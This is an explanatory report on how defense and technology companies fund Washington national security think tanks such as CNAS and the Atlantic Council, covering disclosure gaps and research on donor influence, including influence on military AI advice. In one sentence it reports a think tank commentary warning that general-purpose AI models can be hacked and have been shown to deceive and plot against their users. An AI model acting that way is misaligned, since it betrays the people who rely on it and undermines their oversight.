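# Defense and technology industry funding of national security think tanks and the independence of AI policy advice

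## Who pays for national security think tanks, and how is the money traced?

A think tank is a research organization, usually a nonprofit, that publishes policy advice and tries to get officials to adopt it. Dozens in Washington work on national security, and they now advise the US government on military AI as well as ships, bombers and alliances. Many take money from parties with a stake in that advice: weapons makers, technology companies, the Pentagon, foreign governments, and foundations with their own causes. Critics, chiefly at the Quincy Institute, the Center for International Policy and the Revolving Door Project, say the money shapes what think tanks recommend. The think tanks respond that their authors keep full control of their work.

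Records of think tank funding are incomplete. US law does not require think tanks to name their funders, so most of what outsiders know comes from the donor lists that think tanks choose to publish, usually once a year. Most of these lists give a range for each gift, such as $100,000 to $249,999, rather than the exact amount.

### What think tanks do, and why donors pay

Think tanks publish reports, but much of their work happens out of public view. In the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout describe scholars who advise Congress and the executive branch on pending bills, write questions for hearings, testify at the same hearings and help draft the legislation. Freeman's *U.S. Government and Defense Contractors Fund Top 50 Think Tanks* calls think tanks springboards for future officials. They also give former officials a platform. Their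 influence can be large. According to The American Conservative's *Top 50 U.S. Think Tanks Receive Over $1B from Gov, Defense Contractors*, the Heritage Foundation sent Ronald Reagan more than 1,000 pages of recommendations before he took office and later boasted that he had adopted, or tried to adopt, two-thirds of them.

Donors pay partly for access. The Quincy Institute quotes a 2012 Norwegian report: "Funding powerful think tanks is one way to gain such access." The Wilson Center has advertised that $100,000 a year buys a contact on its leadership team, private discussions with senior program directors and off-the-record events. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, argues that such gifts can be worth as much as lobbying because the law regulates them less. A corporate lobbyist has to register and list the bills at issue, while a scholar can make the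 same case in the same office without doing either. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout allow that donors may also have more innocent motives, such as finding people who already agree with them or supporting research on a neglected subject.

General support pays for a think tank's whole organization, and its managers decide how to spend the money. Project funding pays for one named study or program, so the funder has a say in the question before work starts. A general supporter who dislikes the results can mostly just decline to renew. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one of the largest defense think tanks, says on its *Our Donors* page that it takes both kinds of funding, as well as endowment gifts. But the page groups donors into foundations, companies, governments and individuals, not by the terms of their gifts, so a reader who finds Lockheed Martin on the list cannot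 tell whether the company paid for a study of missile defense or for general expenses such as rent.

Donors' records sometimes supply the missing details. The Ford Foundation publishes each of its grants, including $550,000 in general support for the Quincy Institute, approved in May 2025 and running to March 2027. Pentagon money is harder to trace. The Intercept (2021) found that public descriptions of military contracts with think tanks were nearly always vague, and it followed one "warfighting" contract that reached a research institute through a defense company, Alion.

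### AI companies become military suppliers

For a long time, the companies with the most to gain from defense advice were easy to name. Mergers after the Cold War left five dominant companies selling goods or services to the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025): Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Together they receive about a third of the department's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

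Silicon Valley returned to military work in stages. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced an office in Mountain View, California, to sign deals with technology firms in months instead of years. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to identify people and objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, and Google did not renew its contract. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the work continued with Palantir (data analysis), Anduril (autonomous weapons), Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and Maven is now a permanent program.

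The contracts have since grown. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) lists a 2022 cloud-computing contract with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services worth up to $9 billion, and a 2025 Army contract with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototype tools in warfighting, intelligence and logistics. The paperwork was not public until The Intercept sued for it, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) published the details. The Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year, which is still well under 1% of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion.

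The Pentagon's relationship with AI companies became closer and more contentious in 2026. In the spring, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed agreements to put their AI on classified networks. In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and then labeled the company a supply chain risk. By September, a senior official said the move of classified work from Anthropic to other vendors was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month, an appeals court upheld the label (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon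 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

An AI company now stands to gain or lose from a think tank's advice on testing rules, autonomous weapons or software procurement, much as a shipbuilder does from advice on the size of the fleet. If the company also funds the think tank, the think tank has a conflict of interest, whether or not the money changes its advice.

### Two attempts to count

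Freeman published the first broad count in October 2020, while working at the Center for International Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group. He looked for money that the US government and defense contractors gave between 2014 and 2019 to the 50 top-ranked US think tanks in a University of Pennsylvania index. His data came mainly from what the think tanks published, along with press reports and voluntary disclosures. He found at least 600 donations from 68 sources, worth more than $1.078 billion.

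About $1.029 billion, or 95% of that total, went to the RAND Corporation, which runs federally funded research centers and works directly for the government. RAND also refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department. The other 49 think tanks received about $49 million over six years, an average of roughly $1 million each, but nine of them received about $44 million of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank founded in 2007 that works on defense and military AI, received the most of these nine, about $8.9 million. More than $7 million of that came from contractors, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New report shows more than $1B from war industry and govt*, written by a colleague of Freeman's. The same article notes that eleven of the 50 think tanks disclosed no donors at all, so the totals don't show how much those eleven received.

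Freeman later moved to the Quincy Institute, where he and Cleveland-Stout built the Think Tank Funding Tracker, a public database that went online in January 2025. It lists money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors separately. There are more than 10,000 Pentagon contractors, so the tracker covers only the 100 largest defense companies by revenue, from a list in the trade paper *Defense News*, plus nine others: McKinsey, IBM, Palantir, Boston Consulting Group, Deloitte, General Atomics, Merck, Accenture and MBDA. Merck is a drugmaker, so "contractor money" does not always come from the weapons business.

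The Think Tank Funding Tracker takes its figures from think tanks' donor lists and annual reports, or from the think tanks directly. According to its *About* page, it doesn't use leaked emails or investigative reporting, which the 2020 count partly relied on. Where a donor list gives a range, the tracker counts the low end, so a gift between $250,000 and $499,999 counts as $250,000. The totals are therefore minimums, and they can be far below the actual amounts when the top range has no upper limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' highest tier for corporate members starts at $100,000, so a company that gave $10 million would be listed the same way as one that gave $100,000.

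| | 2019–2023 (50 think tanks) | 2024 (75 think tanks) |
|---|---|---|
| From Pentagon contractors | $34.7 million | $7 million |
| Largest donors | Northrop Grumman $5.6 million; Lockheed Martin $2.6 million; Mitsubishi $2.1 million | Northrop Grumman $1.1 million; MITRE $710,000; Saab $510,000 |
| Largest recipients | Atlantic Council $10.2 million; CNAS $6.6 million; CSIS $4.1 million | Atlantic Council $2.53 million; CNAS $1.42 million; Aspen Institute $625,000 |

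The 2024 column comes from the March 2026 update, announced in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. The earlier total averages just under $7 million a year, so known contractor giving barely changed even though the tracker had added 25 think tanks. That giving is also modest compared with the over $25 million that foreign governments gave in 2024, or the $107 million in revenue that the Council on Foreign Relations alone reported in 2023. The Atlantic Council and CNAS received more than half of the contractor money in 2024.

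The CSIS total in the Think Tank Funding Tracker (2026) does not fit the tracker's 2024 ranking. The home page lists $6.2 million for CSIS since 2019, about $2.1 million more than in the first edition. If that increase came from 2024 gifts, CSIS would rank above the Aspen Institute, which is third with $625,000. Either the update added CSIS gifts from other years or the ranking missed CSIS.

The tracker also grades openness, with up to five stars. A think tank earns one star for publishing a donor list, one for updating it every year, and one if the list has no anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more. Giving exact dollar amounts earns two more stars, while giving ranges earns one, if there are at least four ranges. In the first edition, 18 of the 50 think tanks (36%) scored zero because they revealed almost nothing. *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, a Responsible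 Statecraft article by the tracker's authors, reports that 30 of 75 think tanks (40%) disclosed no donors as of March 2026.

A think tank's rank by known contractor funding depends partly on how much it discloses. CNAS and CSIS each earned four stars, and they rank near the top of the list of contractor-funded think tanks partly because they disclose so much about their donors. The American Enterprise Institute does not publish its donors, so it has no published total to criticize, although a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

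### The money outside the tracker

The Think Tank Funding Tracker excludes private foundations and individual donors by design. It also leaves out most of the technology industry, because its list of contractors starts from traditional defense revenue. Its *All Donors* page lists Palantir at $1.025 million and Anduril at $50,000, but not Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the first three share the $9 billion cloud contract. This is the tracker's biggest gap for anyone interested in AI policy, and the only way to fill it is to read the think tanks' own donor lists.

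The Atlantic Council, the largest known recipient of contractor money, publishes a detailed donor list. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) covers cash received during 2025. The table lists technology companies alongside some of the other donors in the same donation range.

| Funding range | Technology companies | Other donors in the range |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 and over | – | Coefficient Giving; US Department of Defense; embassy of the United Arab Emirates |
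| $500,000–$999,999 | Amazon Web Services | Saab; UK government |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Google | Northrop Grumman; General Atomics |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Amazon.com; Meta; Microsoft | Lockheed Martin; RTX |
| $50,000–$99,999 | NVIDIA; Palantir | Thales; Textron |
| $10,000–$24,999 | Scale AI | MBDA |

The technology companies in the table gave at least $1.16 million, counting each donation at the low end of its range as the tracker does, and nearly $2.5 million at the high end. The tracker's donor categories would include only Palantir's $50,000 of that. Amazon's two entries total at least $600,000, compared with at least $450,000 for Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and RTX combined. The ranges are too wide to be sure Amazon gave more than those three, but it is clearly a donor on a similar scale.

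Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a leading funder of work on AI risk. It appears in the roll's top range, which has no upper limit, and the roll does not list the money's purpose. Eight anonymous donors of $10,000 or more together gave at least another $1.86 million.

CSIS also receives money from both defense and technology companies. Its *Corporations* page lists Amazon, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX in the top range of $250,000 and up. Google and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, and Meta and NVIDIA each gave at least $50,000.

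AI developers have begun to appear by name as donors. The Ronald Reagan Institute, the Washington office of the former president's foundation, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Scale AI on its *Our Supporters* page among the silver members of its Center for Peace Through Strength. Amazon Web Services and Anduril are gold members, and Palantir and Microsoft are "major partners" of the institute as a whole, alongside Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The page gives no amounts, so it shows only that the relationships exist.

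The Quincy Institute, which built the tracker, wants a less militarized foreign policy. It says it chose the tracker's three categories partly because Pentagon contractors and many foreign governments benefit from the policy it opposes, and that it lacked the resources to analyze every kind of donor. The Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 68% of its support as coming from individuals and 32% from foundations, with nothing from weapons contractors or any government, so its own backers fall outside the database. The donor list published in Bacevich's *Letter from our Emeritus Chairman* includes the MacArthur Foundation and the Stand Together Trust at $500,000 or more, the Ford Foundation at $250,000 or more, and the Open Society Foundations and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund at $100,000 or more.

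Anyone can check the figures against the published rolls, so none of this makes them wrong, but it bears on how Quincy presents them. In the 2025 study, Freeman and Cleveland-Stout wrote that nothing in the data "implies any sort of causation" and offered the tracker as a way to spot possible conflicts of interest. The March 2026 press release went further, suggesting that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran. The donor rolls support the earlier, more careful statement, because they cannot show what a scholar would have written without the money.

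## What do critics say about the Center for a New American Security, and how does it answer?

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both former defense officials under President Clinton, founded CNAS in 2007. In a paper released the day CNAS opened, they argued that the United States had to remain "the preeminent leader in the international community." CNAS averages only 45 to 50 full-time employees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but many of its people go on to senior government jobs. Both founders joined the Obama administration in 2009. Robert Work, chief executive in 2013 and 2014, became deputy secretary of defense and set up Project Maven. By early 2021, at least 16 former affiliates were working for President Biden.

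AI is now a large part of CNAS's work. In late 2026, its *Featured Reports* page included a study of AI agents in the Department of War and an essay on human-level AI by Paul Scharre, the center's executive vice president. CNAS opened an AI Policy Lab in November 2026. It also holds unofficial talks with China and Russia on military AI, partly funded by a grant described in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2024).

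### Who funds CNAS

CNAS publishes a list of its donors every year. The table shows the main defense and technology companies on the list for fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020), which was current when CNAS's critics published their main report. The entries come from *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's website about nonprofits.

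| Funding range | Defense companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and over | Northrop Grumman | – |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Huntington Ingalls; Leidos; Leonardo DRS; Lockheed Martin | Cisco; DataRobot; Facebook; Google; Microsoft |
| $50,000–$99,999 | BAE Systems; Bell Textron; Booz Allen Hamilton; L3Harris; Raytheon | Amazon Web Services; IBM; Palantir; Qualcomm |
| $25,000–$49,999 | Boeing; Elbit Systems of America | Applied Materials |

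The defense companies gave at least $1.2 million and the technology companies at least $725,000, counting each gift at the low end of its range. The State Department gave at least $500,000, and two Pentagon offices gave at least $250,000 each. Neal Blue, the chief executive of the drone maker General Atomics, gave at least $250,000 in his own name, so his gift would not appear in a count of company gifts. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the donor list, but it is six years old and predates their military contracts.

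The Quincy Institute counted $1.42 million in Pentagon contractor funding for CNAS in 2024, about 10% of the center's $14.06 million revenue that year. The figures were similar in earlier years, when known contractor funding averaged $1.33 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and revenue averaged $13.9 million a year from 2020 to 2023.

The 10% figure is rough and probably too low, since the tracker uses the bottom of each range and leaves out Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The two numbers may also cover slightly different twelve-month periods, because CNAS's fiscal year ends in September. Money from corporate partners, which CNAS describes as "critical general operating support," can also be worth more to managers, dollar for dollar, than money tied to one project.

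### The bomber report

In February 2021 Brett Heinz and Erica Jung of the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates the corporate ties of government appointees, published a report on conflicts of interest at CNAS. They identified 29 defense companies among its donors, of which Northrop Grumman gave by far the most.

Their central charge was that CNAS had broken its own rule. According to the Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), CNAS's leaders saw no problem in taking defense money while writing about defense in general, but accepted that discussing a donor's specific product creates a conflict. Campbell had gone further in 2009, when Senator Jim Webb asked him about contractor funding and he replied that no CNAS publication touched on anything those companies worked on. Current Affairs' *The Insidious Influence of the Arms Industry on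 Foreign Policy* (2021), a fiercely anti-industry essay, quotes the exchange. Also in 2009, two senior CNAS officials published a report praising private military contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. The report did not mention that CNAS was taking money from some of those contractors, including KBR and DynCorp.

The plainest example is a 2018 CNAS report that recommended the Air Force buy "another 50 to 75" B-21s, a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman was developing. The Revolving Door Project put the value of those sales at $33 billion to $49 billion, or roughly $650 million per aircraft. The report did not disclose that Northrop was one of CNAS's largest donors. CNAS names its donors on its website, but a congressional aide reading the report would have had to know to look there. Almost four months after the conflict came to light, CNAS still had not added a note about it to the report.

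The Revolving Door Project's summary offers no evidence that Northrop paid for the study, suggested the number or saw a draft. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, has since argued for more of the bombers too, according to Arms Control Today's *STRATCOM Pitches Larger B-21 Fleet*. TWZ's *Pathway To Larger B-21 Raider Fleet Was Baked Into Production Ramp-Up Deal* reports that the Air Force has confirmed it is reassessing its long-standing plan for 100 aircraft. Military commands tend to want more equipment, and both developments came years after the CNAS report, so they don't prove that the report was right or uninfluenced, but they do show that someone could want more B-21s without being paid by Northrop. The critics established a failure of disclosure, which one sentence in the report would have fixed.

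### The Emirati study

The critics have a stronger case on drones, because here the money paid for a specific study. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates gave CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. The UAE was fighting in Yemen alongside Saudi Arabia and stood to benefit from looser rules.

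Flournoy, by then chief executive, sent the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, a proposal and asked "whether this is what you had in mind," according to emails reported by The Intercept. When the study was finished, Otaiba wrote that it would "help push the debate in the right direction," as Responsible Statecraft recounts. CNAS then put some of the findings into a public report, in which it urged the Trump administration to loosen restrictions on drone exports and to consider selling armed drones to close partners that accepted principles for their proper use. CNAS also argued that American reluctance was driving countries such as the UAE to buy from China. The Revolving Door Project found no disclosure of the UAE's payment.

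The funder approved the plan, liked the result and went unnamed when the findings became advice to the US government. The emails quoted do not show Otaiba changing a conclusion, and the researchers may well have favored looser rules anyway. They could respectably argue that if China would sell the drones regardless, a US refusal might reduce US influence without preventing their spread. It is also normal for a research contractor to ask whether a proposal is what the client wants. Publishing the results as independent advice without naming the client is much harder to defend, because readers would surely have wanted to know that one of the countries used as an example had paid for the underlying study.

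Heinz found similar omissions outside defense. His Responsible Statecraft article *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* describes a 2015 CNAS report that favored ending the US ban on crude oil exports, and Senate testimony two months later in which Flournoy opposed the restrictions. Neither the report nor the testimony mentioned that CNAS took money from BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell, all of which lobbied Congress on the ban.

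Heinz also points out that companies may give to CNAS because they already agree with it, which is the main difficulty with his case. The paper the founders released on CNAS's opening day fits that explanation. A company that profits from a large military can help people who already want one hire more staff and publish more reports, without needing to change their minds.

### What corporate partners get

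CNAS sells corporate partnerships at three levels and lists the benefits on its website.

| Annual support | Private briefings with experts | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | Up to two | Online briefings on breaking issues; a CNAS staff contact |
| $65,000 | Up to four, one of which can include a top executive | Some private roundtables on specific research projects |
| $125,000 and over | Up to six, two of which can include a top executive | Nominating an executive to the Board of Advisors; CNAS speakers at company events; exclusive events with national security leaders |

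Most of this is access to people, which many Washington think tanks sell. The advisory board is a bigger problem. CNAS states that the board "actively contributes to the development of the Center's research," although it has no formal power over the organization. The $125,000 buys only a chance at a seat, because CNAS must still invite the nominee. Still, Heinz and Jung found that over 70% of the seats belonged to people who worked for a major sponsor, represented several donors or were large donors themselves. An adviser can affect what CNAS studies without editing a report, for example by suggesting that next year's program cover bomber numbers.

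Companies can also pay for a speaking role at CNAS events. For its 2025 conference, CNAS offered this to up to five sponsors paying $50,000 or more each. Each could have a senior executive, chosen in consultation with CNAS, appear as a panelist or speaker. The 2024 speakers included ten serving officials from the administration and Congress.

### How CNAS answers

When Heinz asked for comment in 2021, CNAS spokesman Cole Stevens pointed to the center's published guidelines and donor list. He said CNAS takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres to" its policy on intellectual independence. Under that policy, CNAS keeps sole editorial control of its publications, which reflect only their authors' views. It does not lobby or advocate for anyone. It generally refuses anonymous gifts, though it makes exceptions for individuals. For every gift of $250 or more, it sends the donor a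 letter stating that it accepts the money only if CNAS keeps full control over anything the gift helps produce.

The letters are a real safeguard, because a donor who demanded changes to a report would be breaking written terms that an author could point to. They are less useful against self-censorship, where an author avoids a conclusion for fear of losing a donor who never asked for anything. Flournoy described the risk herself in 2014: "Every funder has intent. They're giving you money for a reason." She added that a think tank has to keep that bias from creeping into its analysis or constraining it. CNAS also promises in its policy to spend donors' money according to their wishes, so a donor that funds a project can still have a large say in what it studies, even if the donor doesn't control the conclusions.

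The defense that CNAS takes no institutional positions is weaker. By that reasoning, the B-21 recommendation belonged to the report's authors and not to CNAS. But CNAS publishes the reports and can decide whether they carry a funding note, so it was responsible for the missing disclosure.

CNAS advertises its four-star rating from Charity Navigator, which rates nonprofits' finances and management on a scale that tops out at four stars. The Think Tank Funding Tracker gives CNAS four stars out of five for openness about its donors, a better score than many of its peers get. Neither rating measures whether donors influence the research.

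### Does the criticism apply to its AI work?

The critics' published cases contain no direct evidence that a donor has shaped CNAS's work on AI. Those cases concern bombers, drone exports, military contractors, China policy and oil, and most of CNAS's current AI work came later. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Emirati arrangement became public through private emails. But anyone can compare CNAS's AI recommendations with what its known donors sell.

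In *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report announced by CNAS (2025), Josh Wallin called for the Pentagon to test AI and autonomous systems in faster, repeated rounds that keep up with the technology while still managing its risks. The donors' interests in this are mixed. Palantir or Northrop Grumman would gain if the tests cleared products sooner but lose if they found more faults. Consultancies such as Booz Allen Hamilton might get paid to run the tests. Toh and Ayoub found that industry leaders are taking a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing the military technologies they profit from.

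The report's launch did not sound like a sales event, because Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that the race with China could lead the military to skimp on testing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he argued that systems rushed into the field would turn out in battle not to work as intended.

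Wallin's next report, *Lessons in Learning*, covered autonomous systems that have to operate together. Pilots can improvise around one another, but drones from different manufacturers need to be programmed in advance to coordinate, as CNAS (2025) explained in announcing the report. Common standards would probably help smaller companies whose products have to work with everyone else's. They would hurt a large supplier that profits from a closed system, where buying one drone commits the customer to the same company's software and spare parts. CNAS has had donors that could be on either side, so the recommendation doesn't obviously favor its funders as a group.

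CNAS has published work on chip exports that some of its donors would dislike. Janet Egan and James Sanders criticized the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 and other advanced AI chips to China, arguing in work summarized by CNAS (2026) that it threatened a key US advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise recommends ensuring that US technology does not aid China's AI development. CNAS's fiscal 2020 donor list included Qualcomm, Applied Materials and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the chip industry generally wants to keep its Chinese customers. This is some evidence of independence from the chip industry, but not from American AI developers, which gain when Chinese rivals have worse chips. Sanders also joined CNAS as part of an AI initiative backed by a foundation, Coefficient Giving, so his work may depend less on corporate money than the bomber study did. The summary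 and introduction of *Superpowers and AGI* on CNAS's website do not name a funder.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder test of disclosure, because CNAS has had funders on several sides of it. The Pentagon, which rejected Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, was among the federal agencies that together gave CNAS $3.985 million between 2019 and 2023. Google and Amazon, both listed as CNAS donors for fiscal 2020, have invested in Anthropic. But Google has also signed an agreement to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it could gain from work that Anthropic loses.

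A CNAS commentary in Foreign Policy (April 2026) mentioned the dispute while arguing that the dangers of military AI go well beyond autonomous weapons. It warned that general-purpose models can fail in unfamiliar ways, can be hacked or manipulated, and have been shown to deceive and plot against their users. That warning is awkward for companies selling such models to the military, including Anthropic, and for the Pentagon, which is in a hurry to use them. If money influenced the article, it isn't clear whose. A useful disclosure would therefore have to name the Pentagon as well as the technology companies, and include both Anthropic's investors and its competitors.

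## Does funding change what think tanks recommend?

Companies may fund CNAS because they already agree with it, as Heinz acknowledged, or their money may change what it recommends. Several possibilities lie between these two, and they require different kinds of evidence.

| How money could matter | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Donors pick think tanks that already agree with them | The think tank held the same positions before the gift and keeps them if the donor leaves |
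| Donors decide which questions get studied | The think tank's topics change after a gift, but its views on any one topic do not |
| Authors censor themselves | Authors admit it in confidence, or write differently after they leave |
| Donors comment on drafts | Emails, or a published report that differs from the draft in the donor's favor |
| Donors buy a particular study | A contract, proposal or invoice |

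Commissioned studies and comments on drafts are the easiest to prove because they leave paperwork. The Intercept (2017), for example, obtained the CNAS invoice for the Emirati study. Self-censorship leaves almost no evidence, because the omitted passages were never written.

Experts disagree about how much the donor's identity matters. In the Quincy Institute's 2025 panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America*, Estefanía Terán Valdez of the research group On Think Tanks argued that the terms of the money matter more than its source, so short-term project funding can limit independence even when it comes from many funders. Benoît Pelopidas, a professor at Sciences Po in Paris, replied that a funder's conflict of interest "changes everything." They could both be right, since the terms of a grant mostly affect what a think tank studies, while the funder's interests affect which answers are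 risky for it to give.

### What think tank staff say

For *No such thing as a free donation* (2022), Pelopidas and his colleague Kjølv Egeland looked up the funding of 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign affairs and national security think tanks. To study self-censorship, they interviewed think tank analysts and the grant managers who fund them. They focused on nuclear weapons, where governments could choose anything from large new arsenals to disarmament. Russia and the United States dismantled about 80% of their arsenals between the mid-1980s and mid-1990s, Pelopidas said on the panel, yet leading think tanks mostly recommend small adjustments.

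All 45 think tanks took money from nuclear weapons contractors, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both. This limits what the survey can show, because the sample has no think tanks without such funding for comparison. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, an essay about the study, Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge that some of the 45 got only a small part of their budget from these sources, and that most don't publish exact amounts. The case for influence therefore depends on the interviews.

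Most of the analysts admitted censoring themselves, and all of them thought self-censorship was a serious problem in the field. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. Analysts sometimes softened their language or conclusions, but more often avoided a topic altogether. Direct censorship was rare. One analyst described a project that ended after a major funder intervened. Another said a think tank went bankrupt when a government cut off its money, "unquestionably" for political reasons, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*.

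The grant managers' accounts are harder to dismiss, since they had no obvious reason to make donors look bad. One manager, at a company that helps produce nuclear weapons, had little interest in the research and gave grants partly to improve the company's image and partly in the hope that recipients would think twice before saying anything harmful to it. According to Sinclair's *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo*, a former grant manager at a nuclear-armed country's defense ministry said that funding potential critics "is a good option" for anyone who doesn't want a debate.

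Egeland and Pelopidas promised anonymity, so nobody else can check the interviewees' stories or ask the funders for their side. Analysts who have clashed with a donor may be more willing to talk than those who haven't, although current employees have reasons to keep quiet. An analyst who avoided a topic also can't be sure what a report on it would have recommended, or whether anyone in government would have listened.

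In the journal article, the authors advise readers to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as "communications or public relations operations," but in the essay they say they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks. The essay fits their evidence better, because interviews can establish that self-censorship happens but can't justify dismissing everything an organization publishes.

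Egeland and Pelopidas think donors have the most influence through what they call perspective filtering, in which funding helps determine which groups of analysts prosper. Pelopidas said in a panel discussion that think tanks anticipate what funders want and hire people who already agree. Each analyst can then be sincere, and a search for altered drafts would find nothing. This weakens the defense that analysts already agreed with their donors, because the donors' money may be the reason those analysts have their jobs.

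### Two cases from inside think tanks

Even leaked emails often don't show whether a donor changed anything. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador who welcomed the CNAS drone study, was also a "strategic partner" of the Atlantic Council. According to The Signal, an online publication, leaked emails show that he had a chance to comment on a draft report about US policy toward Iran. The UAE has a large stake in that policy because Iran is its rival across the Gulf.

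But researchers often show drafts to officials who know the subject, and an Emirati diplomat knows a good deal about Iran. The invitation would be stronger evidence of influence if the Atlantic Council made such offers only to governments that funded it, or if the final report moved toward the Emirati position. The invitation alone doesn't show that either happened. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, went further with a defense contractor that was paying for one of its projects. The contractor got regular briefings and could suggest changes to early drafts, according to a New York Times investigation cited in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023).

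The other case concerns the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. After Saudi officials murdered the Washington Post columnist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, the center's staff drafted a statement that condemned Saudi Arabia's role and called for specific consequences. Brian Katulis, the center's Gulf expert, objected to those consequences by email, according to people who described the exchange to The Intercept (2019). The center then removed them from the statement. The Intercept's sources said the center's leaders later gave the leak of this debate as the main reason for firing staff, but the center denied firing anyone for leaking.

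In Daily Kos' *Why did a left wing think tank let a despotic regime dictate*, a blogger concluded that the UAE, a close Saudi ally, appeared to have influenced the statement. That goes beyond the evidence, because the objection came from an employee, Katulis. The emails might look the same whether he thought the proposed consequences were a bad idea, he worried about offending Gulf governments, or the center favored experts whose views those governments found acceptable.

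### The Ukraine study

Freeman looked for influence on a larger scale in his 2023 study for the Quincy Institute. He searched the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal for mentions of 33 top-ranked US foreign policy think tanks in articles about Ukraine and weapons or military aid. He found 1,247 mentions from March 2022 to January 2023. Of these, 85% were of think tanks that received money from the Pentagon or its contractors, more than seven times as many as were of think tanks that did not.

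| | Think tanks | Media mentions | Mentions per think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took defense money | 21 | 1,064 | 51 |
| Took none | 6 | 147 | 25 |
| Donors unknown | 6 | 36 | 6 |

The 85% means little without the number of think tanks in each group. Of the 27 with known donors, 21 (78%) took defense money. If reporters had picked think tanks from those 27 at random, about 78% of the mentions would have gone to defense-funded ones. The actual share among the 27 was 88%, about ten percentage points higher. That difference could easily arise because reporters call think tanks that employ many military experts, and contractors like to fund those same think tanks.

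The comparison also depends heavily on two organizations. Human Rights Watch accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions in the group without defense money, and the other five average about six each. The Carnegie Endowment is classed as defense-funded in the table, although it gets less than 1% of its money from contractors. When Freeman compares what think tanks said, he puts Carnegie with those that have little or no such funding. If the table did the same, the defense-funded group would have less than four times as many mentions as the other group, instead of more than seven times. The defense-funded think tanks would average 48 mentions each, and the others 37.

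The think tanks' positions are more relevant than how often newspapers quoted them. Freeman found that think tanks with substantial defense funding tended to call for more weapons and sometimes dismissed diplomacy, while Carnegie wrote mostly about Russian politics and Human Rights Watch about war crimes. But Human Rights Watch exists to investigate abuses, so it would probably have written about war crimes regardless of who funded it. Freeman says its mission partly explains why it took no position on arms. He also says he used each think tank's ten most recent Ukraine publications before the invasion's first anniversary in February 2023, but at least four of the articles he quotes came out in March or April.

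The Heritage Foundation could have provided a better test. It had been one of the largest recipients of contractor money, but it told Freeman that it had decided to refuse such funding in 2023. Its president had said he was ready to confront "well-connected defense contractors" over spending. If Heritage became more critical only after the money stopped, that would point to donor influence, whereas an earlier change would mean the funding decision followed its views. Freeman credits the new policy with some of Heritage's independence, but he doesn't establish which came first. He says his study shows a correlation and doesn't prove that funding changed any scholar's position.

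### Before and after a gift

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used the timing of grants to get closer to cause and effect. US agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed regulation before they issue the final rule. The researchers collected nearly a million comments that organizations submitted between 2003 and 2016 and matched them with grants from the charitable foundations of large US companies. They then checked what nonprofits did after a company's foundation gave them money.

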